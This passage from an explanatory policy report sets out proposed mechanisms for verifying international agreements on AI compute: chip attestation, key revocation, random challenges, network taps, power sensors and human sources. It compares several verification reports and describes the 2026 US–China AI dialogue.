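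The chip's first start-up code sits in memory that no update can change. If that code is malicious, it can report an approved fingerprint for any firmware that follows. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest photographing the part of the chip that stores this code.

The two sides also need to agree on the correct fingerprint, because they cannot rely on the chipmaker's list. One option is to jointly simulate an honest start-up on a protected computer that reveals neither the owner's code nor the verifier's tests, and record the resulting fingerprint.

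**Revoking keys.** Revocation is a standard function of cryptographic systems, and Baker and colleagues point out that it keeps a stolen key from becoming a permanent weakness. The right response depends on which key someone has stolen:

| Stolen key | Immediate response | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's device key | The verifier rejects all further signatures from that key | Inspectors examine the chip and register a new key, or retire it |
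| One state's firmware key | Both states check every chip for versions that they did not approve | A jointly signed update replaces the key, and a monotonic counter blocks older firmware |
| The key that certifies device keys | The verifier accepts no new certificates | The parties check the register and certify the genuine chips again |

Requiring both states to sign firmware is poor protection if one steals the other's key, because it would then hold both keys. The victim could still notice, since the chips' attestations would contain the fingerprint of firmware that the victim never signed. Each state could also keep a recovery key offline and use it only to replace its ordinary key.

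The states must also decide whether one of them can revoke a device key without the other's consent. If revocation stopped the chip, a state could use it to shut down its rival's data centres. A safer rule is that revocation invalidates only the chip's evidence. The owner could keep using the chip, but would have to account for its work in some other way until inspectors settled the dispute.

### Showing that approved firmware never stopped running

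Neither secure boot nor a single attestation proves that a chip ran the same firmware all month. Baker and colleagues list several ways to verify that it did.

The verifier can send challenges at random times and require a signed fingerprint in less time than the owner would need to restore the approved firmware. If a restart takes a minute, for example, a one-second limit would rule out a restart while still allowing for ordinary network delays. Location timing needs a much tighter limit because it uses the delay to measure distance.

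If challenges arrive once an hour on average, a chip that runs unapproved firmware for *t* hours escapes all of them with probability e<sup>−t</sup>, which is 37% for one hour and 0.03% for eight. A large secret run would involve thousands of chips for weeks, so it would have practically no chance of escaping every challenge. Missed challenges would be common for innocent reasons, however, and the verifier should treat them like any other missing report.

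Random challenges need a fast connection, which may be impossible at a site cut off from outside networks. A sealed device inside the building could send the challenges and store the replies for inspectors to collect.

A counter in the chip's circuits needs no connection. It would rise with every clock cycle that the chip ran without properly signed firmware, so any increase between two inspections would be evidence of a violation. It must be large enough not to return to zero between inspections. At 1.8 billion cycles a second, a 32-bit counter would return to zero after 2.4 seconds, and a 64-bit counter after about 325 years.

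The verifier can also give the chip a secret password at start-up, which the chip stores in memory that is erased when the power goes off. If the chip can return the password a month later, it has probably been on throughout. An electricity meter outside the chip cannot identify the firmware, but it can detect power use during periods when the chip reports having been off. The meter is the only one of these methods that still works if the chip's reports are false.

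### Checks from outside the chip

Baker and colleagues expect the chips' own security features to remain vulnerable unless there is a major effort to secure them, so they put much of their hope in separate devices. States can add these devices to existing chips, make them as simple as possible and buy them from suppliers they trust.

**Network taps** copy some of the data that passes between chips or servers. The verifier repeats a random sample of the operations and checks whether the traffic fits the declared work. A tap on a server's connection has to handle about 100 GB/s. Even if it kept only one part in 10,000, it would collect about 860 GB a day. Taps between individual chips would reveal more, but they would have to handle about ten times as much data and would require changes to the chipmakers' most advanced proprietary parts.

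Nobody has yet found a way to prove from tapped traffic that a cluster ran only the declared code. Encryption between chips is also a problem, because the tapped traffic is unreadable without the keys. Baker and colleagues suggest sharing the keys only with analysis chips that the data's owner supervises.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (ICML 2026) proposes a schematic design for a "Secure Gateway Device" that uses taps to capture a cluster's traffic for later checks. The aim is to avoid needing a processor that both sides trust.

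**Analogue sensors** measure power, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Verifiers would suspect hidden work if declared jobs ran more slowly than they should, if chips used more power than those jobs need, or if the pattern of power use did not fit the jobs. These checks depend on knowing the chip's true speed, which a dishonest designer could understate. To check the stated speed, verifiers can compare the chip with known models or work out its capacity from microscope images.

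The sensors are imprecise. If the estimate for a fleet of 100,000 H100s had a 5% margin of error, the work of 5,000 chips could go undetected, which is more than the 3,800 needed for the 30-day run described above. Baker and colleagues accept that checks from outside the chip suit situations where a small amount of undeclared work would not be a major concern.

A shared analysis centre would let the verifier rerun work the owner had declared, without carrying the owner's secrets out. The verifier would supply and operate the computers in an inner room, so that the owner could not falsify the results. The owner would control the outer room, block radio signals and check everyone who left, so that only an agreed result, such as "pass" or "fail", came out.

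The other three layers rely on **people**. A violation on this scale would usually need many participants, and the published credits for Llama 3 and Gemini list 529 and 1,254 contributors. A change to a chip's design would also be hard to keep secret, since one interviewee with manufacturing experience said that such changes normally need several approvals and leave a paper trail. Whistleblower programmes could let employees confidentially read some of their employer's declarations and regularly meet the verifier's staff in person. Interviews might expose people who did not intend to report anything. Intelligence agencies could work without the other state's consent.

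These methods need little new technology, but their reliability is hard to estimate. A government could restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched group, and Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people needed for AI development.

The six layers are also not fully independent, because taps, sensors and security features can provide evidence only about work in places the verifier knows about. To find a hidden cluster, the verifier has to track chips from the factory or rely on information from people. A failure of the chip register would therefore weaken several layers at once.

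### How soon it could work

Baker and colleagues do not give a date. They think the layers based on people could offer some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Funding for that research has been a small fraction of the cost of one large AI cluster. They count $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms in 2025.

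Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, without speculative advances. Their plan combines simple verification devices in data centres with one jointly verified data centre for confidential analysis. They expect detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even then.

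MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts more weight on access for inspectors. They could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, while most of the technical methods need years of research. The report assumes strong political will, which two states that suspect each other's hardware may well lack.

The reports agree that no complete system is ready and that verification can begin with inspections and human sources. They differ most on how much a verifier has to watch. Baker and colleagues cover clusters of thousands of chips. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so their system has to include small sites too, which makes verification considerably more expensive. Recent results on low-communication training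 support their assumption.

Feasibility also depends on more than technical readiness. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a more recent classification of verification mechanisms, leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency depends on the consent of its member states and cannot enforce its findings alone, and expects any similar body for AI to face the same limits.

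### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China opened a possible route to such an agreement in September 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share (InfoCom, 2026, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*).

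In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the work had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. None of these announced plans involves inspecting chips or verifying limits on training.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting incidents, not comprehensive governance. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship could support. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents and would probably need technical staff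 to run the channel.

The exchange on testing is the part closest to verification. Both governments have to agree on which tests to run on a declared model, and what counts as a pass, before inspectors can confirm that the model complied with the rules.
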